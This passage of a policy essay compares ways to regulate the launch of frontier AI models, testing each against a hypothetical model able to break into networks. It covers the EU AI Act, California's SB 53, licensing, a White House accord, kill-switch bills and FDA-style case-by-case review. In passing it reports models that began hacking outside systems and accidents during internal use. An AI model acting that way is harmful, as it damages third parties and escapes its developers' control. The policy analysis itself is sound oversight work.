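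The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, so officials should know about the model well before its release. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Several leading developers have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties. Signatories normally send the Commission a report, by launch day, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable.

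The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum is $300 million.

A fine that large gives the developer a good reason to take the duties seriously. But if the final report arrives on launch day, officials then have to read it, question the developer and justify any restriction, which would probably take weeks. Because the developer hosts this model, withdrawing it after three weeks could still prevent most of the harm.

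California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at launch, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It must also follow its own written safety framework. If the developer promised in that framework to use stronger safeguards for a model this good at hacking, Monday's launch would break the law. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of this developer's annual sales.

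Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) assess SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that legislating early can entrench bad rules, while legislating late can leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to produce evidence that legislators can use when writing later laws. They call the law "a critical first step" but say that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, so some readers may want a more detached assessment.

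The Carnegie argument is persuasive for risks that nobody can measure yet. It is weaker for the model in the example, because the developer has already measured the danger and the law gives officials no way to act on the result before launch. Incident reports come even later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, requires them within 72 hours, while the deadlines in SB 53 and the EU's code depend on the severity of the incident.

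### Licensing the company

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licenses for particular models in 2023, but an authority could instead license the whole developer, as in banking. The license could require the developer to contain its models during tests, protect their weights and report test results honestly. Inspectors could check compliance between launches. The license would also cover internal use, where several of the accidents of 2026 happened, and the developer would not need a new one for each version.

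But the license would do little on Monday. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and a licensed developer could launch this one unless its license required separate permission for such an ability. Officials could suspend the license, but that would take all the company's models offline. If each day without the new model costs the public $5 million, a day without any of the company's models might cost $100 million. The developer would know that officials would hesitate to suspend the license unless the danger was enormous. A workable license would have to let officials restrict one model at a time, which means judging exceptional models individually.

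According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), leading AI companies have proposed a private version, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI version could pay for the experts that CAISI can't afford. But it might have only half a dozen large members, so a single firm could dominate it more easily than one could dominate FINRA, which has more than 3,000. Members might also go easy on each other's releases, knowing that their own would soon be judged by the same firms.

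### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks it calls for. Staff monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment. A separate internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

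In the example, the monitoring staff should already have found that the model can break into networks, and the board committee could delay the launch. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls work. If the company launched the model anyway, an honest auditor could still report that the controls had worked, because they had detected the danger.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements, so its effect depends on whether companies listen to their own safety staff. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they sometimes do. But on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Money may also make companies less willing to delay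 releases. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

Some signatories don't see the accord as sufficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense. The four layers would be much more useful if the auditor had to report serious dangers to the government before launch.

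### Notification with a power to object

A law could let a developer launch an AI system unless officials objected within a fixed period, as the EU does for traditional foods from outside the EU. If the period were 30 days, the developer would have to notify officials at least 30 days before launch.

Officials should object to this model because nobody has experience with a model that has this ability, whereas traditional foods have a long record of use. The route would suit the second or third such model better.

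Harmless products are also more likely to be blocked when more authorities can object. If EFSA and the 27 member states each had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a harmless traditional food, objections would block 43% of harmless foods. An AI law could avoid this by letting several agencies raise concerns but giving only one the power to object.

American merger law offers another safeguard. Companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they normally have to persuade a judge to block the merger. The same arrangement for AI would let officials briefly delay Monday's launch, while a court that could examine classified evidence would decide on any longer restriction. It would also partly satisfy Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who wants "independent judges" to have a role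 in AI safety law.

### Self-certification

American food law leaves more of the safety judgment to companies. Since 1958, an ingredient has not needed FDA approval as an additive if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe for its intended use. The company can choose those experts and does not have to tell the FDA their conclusions. Thomas Neltner and colleagues studied 451 safety judgments that companies had voluntarily sent to the agency from 1997 to 2012. In every case, the people who made the judgment worked for the manufacturer or its consultants, or sat on a panel that the manufacturer or consultants had chosen.

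The system can fail badly. In 2022 nearly 400 Americans reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and its maker blamed tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA did not conclude until two years later that tara flour failed to meet the standard for general recognition of safety.

A strict reading of the food standard would exclude the model in the example, because experts cannot generally recognize a model as safe if almost none of them have seen it. But the developer could find three experts who were satisfied with its safeguards, and officials might not hear about the model until customers were using it.

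In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending the practice of letting companies certify their own food ingredients as safe without notifying the agency. The FDA later put a proposal for mandatory notices on its agenda. Companies would still make the first judgment, but officials would at least know which ingredients to question. AI lawmakers should start with self-certification that requires notice, and use it only for models whose published test results show they are no more dangerous than existing ones.

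### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several combinations of these methods in 2026, but none had become law by the end of September. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, 2026).

The bill grew out of the pair's broader Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That act was only a discussion draft, released for comment on 4 June (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). It would also have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its limits on state law would make it do more harm than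 good.

Under the Frontier Act, the developer in the example would have to publish a safety report by the time it launched, but it would not need approval. If it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, it would need a licensed auditor to judge whether its safety measures were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The auditor must report at least every six months. A developer that launches as often as Anthropic would release seven or eight versions in that time. The auditor must also report within seven days if it decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

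The government would therefore license the auditors instead of the models. An auditor would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That discourages careless audits, but it also gives auditors the same incentive to be overcautious that FDA officials have. They can protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and developers may then miss the few important warnings in a long list.

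The commerce secretary could stop the launch with a provisional emergency order if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A mistaken order could therefore keep a harmless model offline for more than twice as long as the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's models.

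A final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. The secretary would have to publish the order and the reasons for it, with any necessary redactions. The order would also have to include the conditions for ending it, which Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic reportedly did not.

The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June controls, because officials could argue that Lutnick's stated reason, possible use by foreign military intelligence, was a different kind of danger.

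A simpler flaw is that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, they could not extend the bill to equally capable models trained with fewer operations.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill's limits on state law are aimed at statutes such as SB 53. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, joined Consumer Reports and others in asking Congress to preserve the states' right to go further. They also asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits.

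Other bills would have given officials different powers over Monday's launch:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control over a model. It would probably not affect Monday's launch, but would require the most powerful models to have a working off switch. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July.
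- Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is a separate bill. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it on 16 September, according to Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*.
- The Secure AI Act, which the Democratic senator Mark Warner proposed in July, would give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release. The NSA could advise the developer, but King & Spalding notes that the developer would need no approval and would not have to fix what the tests found.
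- Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would make the Energy Department test the most advanced systems. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The bill that failed in the Senate on 29 September was a newer one from Warner. It would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's account mentions no requirement that the board approve each model before release. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz objected that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. His objection doesn't show that a majority opposed the bill.

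Another Senate draft came closer to case-by-case approval. It would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September.

Several of these bills would give officials information about a dangerous model before launch but no ordinary power to act on it. If the NSA found during its 21 days that the safeguards were useless, it could only advise the developer. Mandatory access would still improve on the voluntary reviews of Executive Order 14409, because a developer could not simply opt out. The minimum fine in Warner's July bill is $100,000 a day, which is less than 0.4% of this developer's daily sales, so a court would have to impose far more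 to deter a developer in a hurry to launch.

### Individual review for new dangers, rules for later models

A law could require individual approval only when a model reaches a new level of danger, and apply a standing rule to similar models later. The FDA does this for some medical devices. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, the first software that could detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. IDx-DR fit no existing device category, so the FDA reviewed it individually, using a trial with 900 patients. The FDA then created a category for such software, with requirements for clinical testing, software checks and user training. The maker of a rival product, EyeArt, brought it to market in 2020 by showing that it was substantially equivalent to IDx-DR.

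For AI, the process could work like this:

1. The first model to reach a listed level of danger, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, needs individual approval.
2. The authority publishes its decision, including how strong the safeguards had to be and why. It keeps the exact test questions secret.
3. It reviews the next one or two similar models individually too, and compares how their safeguards performed after release.
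4. It proposes a rule based on those cases and invites public comment.
5. Later models at the same level follow the rule. Their developers submit test results and can launch after a short period unless officials object.
6. A model that reaches a higher level needs individual approval again.

Suppose the authority decides 10 hours of resistance to expert attack is too little, so the developer strengthens the safeguards until they last 40 hours. After release, monitoring shows that a few criminals still get through, mostly by opening hundreds of accounts. The authority approves the second model on condition that the developer checks the identity of anyone who wants to use the hacking features, and misuse falls sharply. The third model has safeguards that last 80 hours but no identity checks, and misuse rises again. The rule could then require 40 hours and identity checks, because the cases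 suggest the checks matter more than another 40 hours of resistance.

Three cases can't prove this, since the models and their customers would differ in other ways. Making the decisions easy to compare would help. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. A fixed list of outcomes and written reasons would let outsiders check whether the rule followed from the cases.

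The authority should base the rule on more than the absence of a disaster. If three models have caused no serious harm, the chance of serious harm from each could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten such models, it could still be as high as 26%. Detailed evidence about how people attacked the safeguards, and whether the tests had predicted those attacks, is far more useful than a short record without accidents.

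Medical devices also show how such a system can go wrong. For years, a manufacturer could get a new hip implant cleared by comparing it with an older one, which another company had compared with a still older one. The DePuy ASR, a metal-on-metal hip, reached the American market this way without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and many patients had needed a second operation. An AI authority should therefore compare each later model with the one it reviewed in full, as it should when judging updates.

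This design puts most of the burden on the first developer. It waits for a full review while its rivals learn from the published decision, and one of them may be ready to launch by the time the rule takes effect. Giving the first developer exclusive use of its data, as EU food law does, would be a poor reward, because other developers need that evidence to make their models safe. The government could instead pay for the tests in the first cases. Two advantages would also offset some of the burden: the first developer launches first, and the authority builds the rule around safeguards it already uses. The second advantage is a reason to review more than one company's model before writing the rule.

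The savings could be large. If three busy developers launched 45 versions a year between them and five of those reached a new level of danger, CAISI could spend $2.5 million on each of the five and still have over $60,000 of its $15 million left to check each of the other 40.

The rule should expire after perhaps two years unless the authority renews it. By then, defenders may have fixed the weaknesses that made the ability dangerous, or anyone may be able to download a model that has it. In either case, the rule would delay new models without preventing much harm. If attackers found a reliable way around the required safeguards, the authority would need to suspend the rule at once and review the next model individually.
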